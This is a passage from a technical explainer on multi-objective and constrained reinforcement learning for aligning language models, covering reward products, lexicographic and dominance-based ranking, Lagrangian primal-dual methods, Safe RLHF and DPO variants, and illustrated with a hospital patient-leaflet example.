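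On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the threshold flagged were unsafe (precision of 0.89), but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it (recall of 0.55). If untagged prompts had the same rates, the rule would have scored nearly half of the unsafe responses to them on helpfulness. Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of helpfulness prompts and called 31.5% a tie, but that comparison tests the whole training process and is only weak evidence about this rule.

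### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completions method, introduced with GPT-5, multiplies two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, start from a weakness of training models to refuse. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for technical details on igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered in full when they phrased the request as an engineering problem, but refused outright when the wording sounded more suspicious. Its behaviour depended on the user's apparent intent, although a full answer to either request would have given the same information.

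Safe-completions score the response instead:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score $h$, which also runs from 0 to 1, is high if the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

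The product $h \cdot s$ rewards extra helpfulness ($h$) only in proportion to safety ($s$), so a severely unsafe answer gains nothing by being more detailed, whereas under a sum it would gain the full amount. The product still lets helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. A very helpful answer with a borderline violation ($h = 1$, $s = 0.5$) earns 0.5, more than a perfectly safe answer with $h = 0.4$. The product also gives a useless refusal ($h = 0$, $s = 1$) the same reward of 0 as a dangerous answer ($h = 1$, $s = 0$), although a hospital would much prefer the refusal. Scoring indirect help reduces this problem, because a refusal that tells the patient whom to call then earns some reward.

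Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair were similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. A language-model judge graded four responses from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and rated only the safe responses for helpfulness, from 1 to 4.

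In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both harmless and harmful uses. They left safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

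Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity:

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The failures also became milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A safety score that penalizes severe violations more than mild ones encourages milder failures.

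These results support safe-completions as a package, but they don't show that a product is better than a sum. OpenAI also changed the examples that the models imitated before reinforcement learning, and the comparison included no model trained on the sum of the same two scores. The experiments also concern people who might misuse an answer. Applying the results to a leaflet, where the danger is that a patient follows bad advice, is an extrapolation.

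### Zero rewards and noisy scorers

If every leaflet in a group contains a severely dangerous instruction, every minimum and every product is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group under GRPO. GDPO's conditioned reward has a similar gap when no response meets its condition. The lack of signal is partly useful, because a sum would train the policy to write the same dangerous leaflets more fluently, but it also doesn't help the policy become safer. Grading by severity, as OpenAI does, gives some help. Even if two otherwise perfect leaflets have safety scores of only 0.05 and 0.10, GRPO scales up that difference and reinforces the safer one.

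The same scaling also enlarges a scorer's mistakes. Noise causes a further problem for a minimum, because the lowest score is often one that is too low. Suppose each of four scorers is independently off by 0.1, with equal chances of being too high or too low. A leaflet whose true scores are all 0.8 gets a minimum of 0.9 only if all four errors are upwards, which has a 1 in 16 chance. Otherwise it gets 0.7, so its average reward is 0.71. A second leaflet truly scores 0.75 on one objective and 1.0 on the rest. Its minimum always comes from the weak objective and averages 0.75. The second leaflet therefore gets a higher average reward, although its true minimum is lower.

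At a hard threshold, a small error can change the whole reward. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) encourages the policy to stay away from the region where a safety classifier is undecided. Its reward is

$$r = u + |t - 0.5|,$$

where $u$ is a helpfulness score and $t$ the classifier's probability. A response at 0.5 gets no bonus, and one at 0 or 1 gets 0.5. The formula gives a clearly dangerous response the same bonus as a clearly safe one. That makes sense only if a filter blocks the dangerous response before anyone reads it. Without such a filter, a hospital would have to reward distance on the safe side only.

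### Strict priority and slack

Suppose the hospital ranks the drafts lexicographically, with safety first, then accuracy, procedure and fluency as successive tie-breakers. Safety eliminates D, accuracy eliminates B and F, and procedure eliminates C, which leaves A, the leaflet written in ward abbreviations. A's fluency score of 0.2 had no effect because no other draft tied with it on the first three objectives.

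*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies *thresholded lexicographic orders*, which treat all scores above a target as equal. With targets of 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for both accuracy and procedure, A and C tie on all three, and C wins on fluency.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a slack, $\tau$, instead of a fixed target. An option survives each comparison if it is within $\tau$ of the best remaining one. Their first algorithm learns to predict every reward separately for each possible action, and chooses as follows:

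1. Start with all available actions.
2. Find the highest predicted value for the first reward and discard every action that falls more than $\tau$ below it.
3. Do the same for the second reward among the actions that remain, and so on down the list.
4. Pick at random from the survivors.

The agent also takes some actions at random to explore, and updates its predictions as rewards arrive.

The slack is necessary because predictions are never exact. Suppose each action is a whole leaflet, and two leaflets are equally safe but have predicted safety scores of 0.981 and 0.979. With no slack, the agent discards the second before it considers accuracy or fluency. With a slack of 0.01, it keeps both and chooses between them on the next objective. Skalse and colleagues point out that the same mistake can occur if the slack shrinks towards zero faster than the predictions converge.

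Too much slack sacrifices some of the first objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that with slack $\tau$, the eventual loss is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If the agent chooses a whole leaflet at once, $\gamma$ can be 0 and the loss is at most $\tau$. If it chooses one token at a time with $\gamma = 0.99$, a slack of 0.01 permits a loss of up to 1, the entire safety scale. The same bound applies to the second objective, but there is none for the third and later ones. To guarantee all of them, the slack must be smaller than any real difference between two actions, and developers usually can't know in advance how small those differences are.

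The second algorithm changes the policy directly, as language-model training does. It maximises average safety, records the level reached as $k_1$, and then maximises average accuracy while keeping safety at $k_1 - \tau$ or above. (In practice the stages overlap, with slower learning for lower priorities.) A Lagrange multiplier enforces the condition:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(k_1 - \tau - K_1)\big).$$

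Here $K_1$ is the current average safety and $\eta$ is the step size. If $k_1$ is the highest safety the policy can reach, $K_1$ never exceeds it. With $\tau = 0$, the multiplier can then rise but never fall, apart from sampling noise, so every dip in safety permanently increases the weight on safety relative to accuracy. With $\tau = 0.01$, the multiplier falls whenever safety is within 0.01 of its maximum, which restores some of the relative weight on accuracy. Slack also resolves the continuity objection to strict priority, since the hospital no longer has to make every answer useless for a tiny gain in safety.

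Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithms on small control problems, not on text. In one, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares to reach a goal, and is pushed in a random direction a tenth of the time. The lexicographic version of a standard value-based method was the safest but never earned reward for reaching the goal, which resembles over-refusal. Two policy-based versions were about as safe as most of the competing methods and earned more reward than any of them.

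In another test, an agent had to drive through a busy intersection. Every method crashed about as often as a driver choosing actions at random, but the lexicographic methods still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. That description wouldn't suit a hospital, where the equivalent is a policy that becomes fluent but can't learn to be safe. Giving safety strict priority therefore doesn't ensure an acceptable level of safety. Its advantage is that developers don't need to know beforehand what level is attainable, whereas a fixed limit requires them to choose one.

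### Ranking by dominance

Strict priority requires an order of importance, but dominance does not. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, use dominance to recover information that an earlier method, GD²PO, discards. GD²PO standardises each reward within the group, as GDPO does, and then drops every response that is above average on one reward and below average on another. GPDPO keeps this filter for the ordinary update and adds a second source of training:

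1. Find all pairs in the group in which response $y_w$ dominates $y_l$ and the filter dropped at least one of the two.
2. For each response, compute $u(y)$, the average over its tokens of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.
3. Give each pair the loss $-\log \sigma\big(0.1\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as $y_w$ becomes more likely relative to $y_l$.
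4. Average these losses, multiply by 0.1 and add the result to the usual loss. Only the dropped responses receive updates from this term.

Suppose a group contains leaflets A to D and draft E, which repeats D's dangerous advice in broken grammar. Each of the five is above average on something and below average on something else, so the filter drops them all. The only dominance relation is that D beats E, so GPDPO would learn only to prefer the well-written dangerous leaflet to the badly written one. That preference is correct, but dominance can't show that both leaflets are unacceptable.

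Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to call software functions, rewarding correctness, longer reasoning and, in some runs, format. The table shows the percentage of 597 test questions that each model answered correctly.

| Rewards and model size | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewards, 1.7 billion | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Two rewards, 4 billion | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
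| Three rewards, 1.7 billion | 59.8 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| Three rewards, 4 billion | 64.2 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

GPDPO came first all four times, but its lead over the runner-up ranged from 3 to 15 questions, and each figure comes from a single training run. A more informative test used the sum of the rewards, instead of dominance, to decide which response in a pair was better. Accuracy for the smaller model with two rewards then fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, below GD²PO. This suggests that the benefit came from choosing pairs on which the rewards agreed, although this result also comes from a single run.

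Dominance was common in these experiments partly because ties were common. In about 88% of the pairs that GPDPO used with two rewards, the responses tied on one reward and differed on the other. Learned scorers that give long decimals would rarely produce exact ties, so dominance would be less common with them. Dominance also becomes rarer as objectives are added. If scores are independent and never tie, one response dominates the other in half of all pairs with two objectives, 1 in 8 with four, and 1 in 128 with eight. A group of four responses contains only six pairs, so with eight objectives most groups would contain no dominance. Correlated scores would make it more common. Xu and colleagues tested no more than three rewards.

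Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-GRPO*, get a signal from groups without any dominance by measuring how close each response comes to being dominated. For responses $j$ and $i$, they compute the smallest amount that, added to all of $j$'s scores, would make $j$ at least match $i$ on everything:

$$I(j,i) = \max_m\,(r_{i,m} - r_{j,m}).$$

The *fitness* of response $i$ subtracts a penalty for every other response in the group, and GRPO then standardises the fitness values as if they were rewards:

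$$R_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} e^{-I(j,i)/0.05}.$$

The penalty is close to 0 if $i$ has a clear lead over $j$ on some objective, and at least 1 if $j$ matches or beats $i$ on all of them. For leaflets A to D, with D's safety at 0, the advantages are −0.51, −0.48, 1.50 and −0.51. C is well ahead, but D, the dangerous leaflet, gets the same advantage as A, the unreadable one. The formula uses only the objective on which a response has its largest lead, so D's fitness is the same whether its safety score is 0.8 or 0.

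In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a sequence of topics for a student to practise, with rewards for learning, variety, suitable difficulty and matching the requested length. Software simulated the students using records from two teaching platforms. Learning was measured as the share of the possible improvement in test score that the student achieved. On this measure, for sequences of 20 topics, IB-GRPO reached 0.77 on one dataset and 0.59 on the other, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 for the best competing system. But the IB-GRPO model had first been trained to imitate sequences from a search algorithm and from other trained agents, so these figures don't isolate the effect of dominance. A fairer comparison with GDPO changed only how rewards were converted into advantages. It favoured IB-GRPO overall, but the published chart rescales each objective separately, which hides the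 size of the difference.

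## Maximising one objective within limits on others

Unlike dominance, a limit on average cost can rule out a policy as unacceptable. Training then maximises the policy's usefulness within that limit.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a reward for each step and a discount factor $\gamma$. The constrained version adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ with limits $b_1, \dots, b_m$. A policy is *feasible* if it keeps the expected total of every cost within its limit:

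$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The goal is the feasible policy with the highest expected total reward.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the scorers give zero reward and zero cost to every token except the last. Without discounting, each total is then a single score for the finished text, and the whole response counts as one action. This gives the hospital's original problem, in which training maximises the average reward $\mathbb{E}[r]$ while keeping the average cost $\mathbb{E}[c]$ at or below the limit $d$.

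This one-step reduction is enough for a leaflet, but it doesn't cover conversations. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the multi-step form because people may go on talking to a model indefinitely. They apply their limit to the discounted total over the whole exchange.

### The Lagrangian and the update of λ

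The *Lagrangian* charges the policy a price λ for every unit of cost above the limit and credits it the same price for every unit below:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\,r\,] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\,c\,] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

To see why this helps, imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to minimise $L$. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, so $L$ equals the average reward. A policy that maximises $L$ against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

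The *dual problem* reverses the order by fixing λ first and then choosing the policy. For a fixed λ, ordinary training on the single reward $r - \lambda c$ finds the best policy. The value of the dual problem can't be lower than the constrained optimum, because a policy within the limits incurs no net penalty. The two values are equal, a property called *strong duality*, if policies may randomise and at least one policy lies strictly inside every limit (*Slater's condition*).

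When λ rises by one unit, $L$ changes by $d - \mathbb{E}[c]$. Moving λ in the direction that lowers $L$ gives its update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar c - d)\big).$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost of the latest responses and $\eta$ is a step size. Training alternates between this update and a policy update on $r - \lambda c$. (The policy update has to preserve the relative sizes of reward and cost, which standardising inside GRPO does not always do.)

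### Three answers and one limit

Suppose a policy can answer a patient's question in three ways, and the limit on average cost is 0.05. The last three columns show $r - \lambda c$.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | λ = 6 | λ = 7 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the refusal meets the cost limit of 0.05 on its own, and its reward is 0.1. A policy that gives the careful answer half the time and refuses otherwise also meets the limit, with an average cost of exactly 0.05 and an average reward of 0.45. No other mixture within the limit has a higher average reward, because the careful answer adds the most reward per unit of cost. Compared with refusing, it adds 0.7 in reward for 0.1 in cost, a ratio of 7, while the ratio for the detailed answer is only 2.25.

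The optimal λ is also 7. At λ = 7, the best penalised reward is 0.1, and adding back the credit of 7 × 0.05 gives 0.45, the same as the constrained optimum. The sum is higher, at 0.5, for both λ = 6 and λ = 8, so λ = 7 solves the dual problem.

The best response to λ is never to refuse when λ is below 7 and always to refuse when it is above 7. Suppose training starts at λ = 6.9 with a step size of 4, and the policy fully adapts to each new λ. The policy first gives only careful answers, so the cost is 0.05 over the limit and λ rises to 7.1. The policy then refuses everyone, so the cost is 0.05 under the limit and λ falls back to 6.9, and the cycle repeats forever. Averaged over all updates, the policy gives the careful answer half the time, as it should. But a developer who stops training has to release one checkpoint, which either has twice the permitted cost or refuses every patient. With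 a smaller step size, λ stays closer to 7, but the policy still switches between answering every patient and refusing every patient.

### How the KL penalty smooths the switch

With a KL penalty, the best response to λ spreads probability across the answers instead of always giving one. Each answer has probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$, the earlier formula with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the policy gives the careful answer 52.5% of the time at λ = 6.9 and 47.5% at λ = 7.1. With the same step size of 4, each update now moves λ about a tenth of the remaining distance to 7. At β = 0.01 those shares are 73% and 27%, and below about β = 0.005 λ cycles again.

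The penalty also changes the λ required to meet the limit. Suppose the reference model refuses 10% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 45% of the time. At β = 0.1 and λ = 7, the policy gives the careful answer 82% of the time, and its average cost is 0.082. The policy meets the limit only once λ reaches 8.5.

These calculations assume that the policy reaches its best response before λ changes. In practice the policy changes gradually and lags behind λ. By the time the cost falls to the limit, λ is too high, so the cost keeps falling. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses the simplest such problem, whose objective is the product of the two variables. Ordinary updates spiral away from its solution, and with a step size of 0.1 the distance from it grows by 0.5% per update.

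They also show that a KL penalty doesn't always fix this. Their example has one prompt with two possible answers. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the model may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, so the solution is to leave the model unchanged, with λ = 1. Yet with β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates never converged.

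Those steps are large for such a problem. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that simultaneous updates would converge with steps below about 0.24, and that this threshold is proportional to β, so a weak KL penalty would need small steps.

### What a limit adds to a weighted sum

Under strong duality, the constrained optimum maximises a weighted sum, $r - \lambda^* c$, for some fixed weight $\lambda^*$. With a KL penalty in the objective, the maximiser is unique. A developer who knew $\lambda^*$ in advance could then get the same policy by training with that weight, so setting a limit doesn't make any new policy reachable.

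But nobody knows $\lambda^*$ beforehand. In the example it depended on the reference model and β, and it also depends on the prompts and scorers. If the hospital replaces its reward scorer with one that runs from 0 to 10, and scales β to match, $\lambda^*$ goes from 7 to 70, but the limit stays at 0.05. A limit also lets λ fall to zero when it isn't needed. If the limit were 0.5, the policy could always give the detailed answer, and a fixed weight of 7 would make answers less useful to gain safety the hospital hadn't asked for.

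The final value of λ also measures how fast the average reward rises as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would allow careful answers 60% of the time and raise the average reward by 7 × 0.01 = 0.07. A hospital that thinks the limit sacrifices too much reward can reconsider it.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues at Peking University brought this method to language models. Their experiments are old, but researchers still use their data and scorers.

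In Safe RLHF, annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, with safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories such as violence, privacy and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the combined ones.

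The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The cost model $C$ learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_s$ the less harmful, its training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_s)\big) - \log\sigma\big(l_h\, C(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(l_s\, C(y_s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and a label $l$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two responses in the right order. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the scale a boundary and therefore gives a limit of zero a meaning. On test data the first cost model put 95.6% of responses on the correct side. The models for the next two rounds managed about 85%.

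Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but found this hard to enforce and limited the average instead. Because costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If three responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 9, the average is −1.5, which meets the limit even though one response in four is harmful.

To keep λ positive, Safe RLHF updates its logarithm:

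$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar c - d).$$

With λ = 1, α = 0.01 and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ rises by 2%. The estimate $\bar c$ is a moving average, so one unusual batch has little effect. The policy update uses PPO and divides $r - \lambda c$ by $1 + \lambda$, which stops a large λ from producing large updates. At λ = 7, reward gets an eighth of the weight and cost gets seven-eighths. The KL penalty has a fixed coefficient, so it becomes stronger relative to the reward as λ rises.

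The team put Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, through three rounds of this process. In each round, they collected new responses and judgements, trained new scorers and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also *red-teamed* the current model, attacking it with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and added the successful attacks to the training prompts.

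Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful on the evaluation prompts, and only 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness over Alpaca-7B. (Elo is a rating system from chess, and these gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.)

This is a large improvement, but the limit is only one possible cause. The later rounds also added new data and red-teaming, and the limit changed from 0 to −3 after the first round. Dai and colleagues did not run three rounds with the same data and a fixed weight for comparison. A tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase went into the evaluation set, so the tests included the kind of attack the model had trained on. The other evaluation prompts came from the 14 harm categories and from public datasets, so the results give little evidence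 about over-refusal of ordinary requests.

A comparison within the first round comes closer to testing the method. Dai and colleagues trained models with the fixed reward $r - \nu c$, setting ν to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

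Dai and colleagues conclude that fixed weights can't resolve the tension between the two objectives. In theory, though, some fixed weight should do just as well, so the advantage must come from something the theory leaves out. The best weight may lie between two of those they tried. Alternatively, adjusting λ during training may help while the policy is still far from its optimum. Safe RLHF also scales its updates differently, which changes the influence of the KL penalty. The experiment is good evidence that adjusting λ is easier than guessing it, especially as each guess takes a full training run.

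Training on a single overall preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Replacing Safe RLHF's cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier also improved harmlessness much less.

### Limits without a reward model

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy. Several later methods train fewer models by building on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of $\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, plus a constant for each prompt. The policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward, and training adjusts the probabilities until the implied rewards match the preferences.

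A limit makes this harder, because the policy should be optimal for $r - \lambda c$ and no annotator has ranked responses by that combination. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, solve the problem in four steps:

1. Train a policy $\pi_r$ by ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs alone.
2. For the current λ, compute the cost that a new policy π implies for each response. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives, apart from a constant,

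$$c(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\, \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

3. Train π so that the more harmful response in each harmlessness pair has the higher implied cost.
4. Estimate the new policy's average cost, update λ and return to step 2.

Under the formula in step 2, a response has a high implied cost if the new policy writes it less often than the policy trained only for helpfulness. With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, cutting a response's probability to a quarter gives it an implied cost of 0.07. With a larger λ, the same difference in cost requires a bigger cut.

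Step 4 needs more than preference pairs, because they show which response is worse but not how harmful the average response is. Du and colleagues' method calls for asking people several times whether each sampled response is safe, but they found this too expensive and used two other versions. In the first, they fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes the method a weighted sum with no limit. In the second, they took the model trained at λ = 2, added a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, and trained for 20 more steps with an adjustable λ. As intended, λ rose while the cost was too high and then fell.

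Both versions beat every competitor on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, neither matched Safe RLHF's third-round model, which needed far more memory to train, but some of the other published results on those prompts are hard to reconcile with that ranking. Harmlessness is the average cost with its sign reversed, and higher scores are better in both columns.

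| Setting | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable λ, limit 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| Adjustable λ, limit 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| Adjustable λ, limit 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Adjustable λ, limit 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixed λ = 3, no limit | 10.6 | 0.1 |

Du and colleagues chose 1.495 as the best limit and report that the adjustable version clearly improves on the fixed one, but in these figures the fixed version does far better on both scores. Helpfulness also jumps by nearly 6 points when the limit moves from 1.495 to 1.5, which looks more like instability than a response to the limit. All four limits are positive, which puts them on the unsafe side of a scale where zero marks the boundary. I wouldn't choose between the two versions on this evidence.

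Another approach finds λ before training the policy at all. With a KL penalty, the dual problem has an explicit formula:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}\Big] + \lambda d.$$

Everything in it comes from the reference model and the scorers, so a developer can sample responses once, score them and find the λ that makes $D$ smallest. For the reference model that refuses 10% of the time, this again gives a λ of 8.5. Du and colleagues credit the approach to Huang and colleagues (2024). The approach assumes that training will then reach the ideal policy, which a real network may not do. It also relies on the sample. If the reference model writes a useful and safe answer only once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none.

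SafeDPO, a 2025 method, does not use λ. If annotators found an unsafe response more helpful than a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe one is preferred. It then runs ordinary DPO. SafeDPO trains only one model, but it did much worse than primal-dual DPO in Du and colleagues' tests, and it does not let the hospital set a limit.

MOPO (*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, 2025) sets minimum scores instead of limits on cost. It learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, maximising one objective while keeping the others above adjustable floors. The hospital could maximise fluency with floors under accuracy and procedure. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes MOPO, criticises Lagrangian methods because they often enforce limits weakly or oscillate. On artificial problems with a known Pareto front, MOPO recovered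 the front accurately. On real data, it matched or beat competing methods at writing assistant replies and Reddit summaries, including in some tests with phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* leaves a rigorous analysis to future work, so it has not yet been proved that the floors hold.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed but charge only for cost above the limit:

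$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[\,r\,] - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[\,c\,] - d\big).$$

In the three-answer example, a fixed weight of 10 on the whole cost makes the policy refuse everyone. With the same weight on only the excess over the limit, the best policy is the correct mix of half careful answers and half refusals. Careful answers raise the reward without penalty until the cost reaches the limit, after which each additional one adds 0.7 in reward but incurs a penalty of 1. Any weight λ above 7 gives the same result, so the developer doesn't have to find an exact value. At λ = 5, however, the penalty is too small, and the policy gives careful answers every time.

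Pandit and colleagues prove that if λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, the best policy under this objective earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the limit by at most ε. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the proof requires λ to be at least twice as large. For rewards from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.01, λ would have to be at least 100. In practice, they use a moderate λ that they choose by experiment.

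The drawback of a large λ is that random variation between batches could make the policy shift abruptly, even though no multiplier oscillates. The penalty applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. At λ = 100, the push towards refusals when the average is above the limit is 13 times as strong as the push towards careful answers when it is below.

Pandit and colleagues also criticise Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average, which can mean an average over training updates or over responses. The fixed penalty removes the averaging over updates, but they acknowledge that their own limit still applies to an average over responses.

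Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because they also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. They give good examples of why one might replace it. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, the response suggests calling a locksmith, and Safe RLHF's cost model rates the response unsafe. The rating seems to depend on the words rather than the meaning.

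Their theoretical objection is weaker. They argue that rankings outnumber labels, since five responses produce ten pairs but only five labels, and can therefore push a safe response's cost above zero. But Dai and colleagues' published loss includes two label terms for every pair, so the rankings don't outnumber the labels. Dai and colleagues also found that a plain classifier worked worse than their combined cost model. The two teams used different data and classifiers, and the question remains open.

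### Getting a usable final model

Many guarantees for constrained training apply to an average over all updates rather than to the last checkpoint. Du and colleagues' theorem, for example, applies to a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training. In the cycling example, a random draw gives patients a careful answer half the time, but only if the hospital keeps both checkpoints and draws again for each patient. If it draws once and deploys the result, either all patients get careful answers or all get refusals.

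An alternative is to average λ over training and use the average to define the final policy, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) does in its simulations. If λ alternates between 6.9 and 7.1, its average is 7, and with a KL penalty this corresponds to a single policy with the right mixture. The same paper sets its limit on helpfulness, requiring at least 70% of the estimated available improvement. A hospital that worries more about useless answers than harmful ones could also set its limit on helpfulness.

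Li and colleagues change the updates themselves. Their *optimistic* method replaces the current excess cost, $g_t$, with a forecast:

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

If the excess has fallen from 0.05 to 0.02, the forecast is −0.01. The method therefore starts to lower λ before the cost reaches the limit, while the ordinary update would still raise λ. The last checkpoint provably converges to the solution when the policy can represent any probabilities. When the policy is a neural network, it converges to a region around the solution, whose size depends on how accurate each policy update is. In the two-answer example, the optimistic updates settled.

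Li and colleagues also tested the method on Alpaca-7B with scorers from Safe RLHF. It met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the standard updates ended with worse safety. But they chose step sizes to make the standard method unstable, with a policy learning rate about 5 times Safe RLHF's and a λ step at least 12 times as large. The test therefore shows that optimism makes large steps safer, but doesn't establish that it beats a carefully tuned standard run. They also measured the results with the same kind of scorers that had trained the policy.

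Liu, Kline and Wei prove convergence for conversations of unlimited length, using human comparisons instead of trained scorers. Their policies store a separate probability for every action in every state, which is impossible for a language model. The proof therefore supports the method in principle but does not cover its use with language models.

Other methods change the limit or when it applies. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that a model is safe, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method applies the limit while a frozen model generates text.

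### When the limits cannot all be met

All of this assumes that some policy lies strictly inside the limits. Du and colleagues consider this reasonable because a model can always refuse harmful requests. In a hospital, though, a refusal can itself do harm. Suppose the scorer therefore gives a refusal a cost of 0.06, while the limit stays at 0.05. Every policy's average cost then exceeds the limit by at least 0.01, so λ rises at every update without bound. Once λ passes 17.5, the policy refuses everyone, but its cost is still above the limit.

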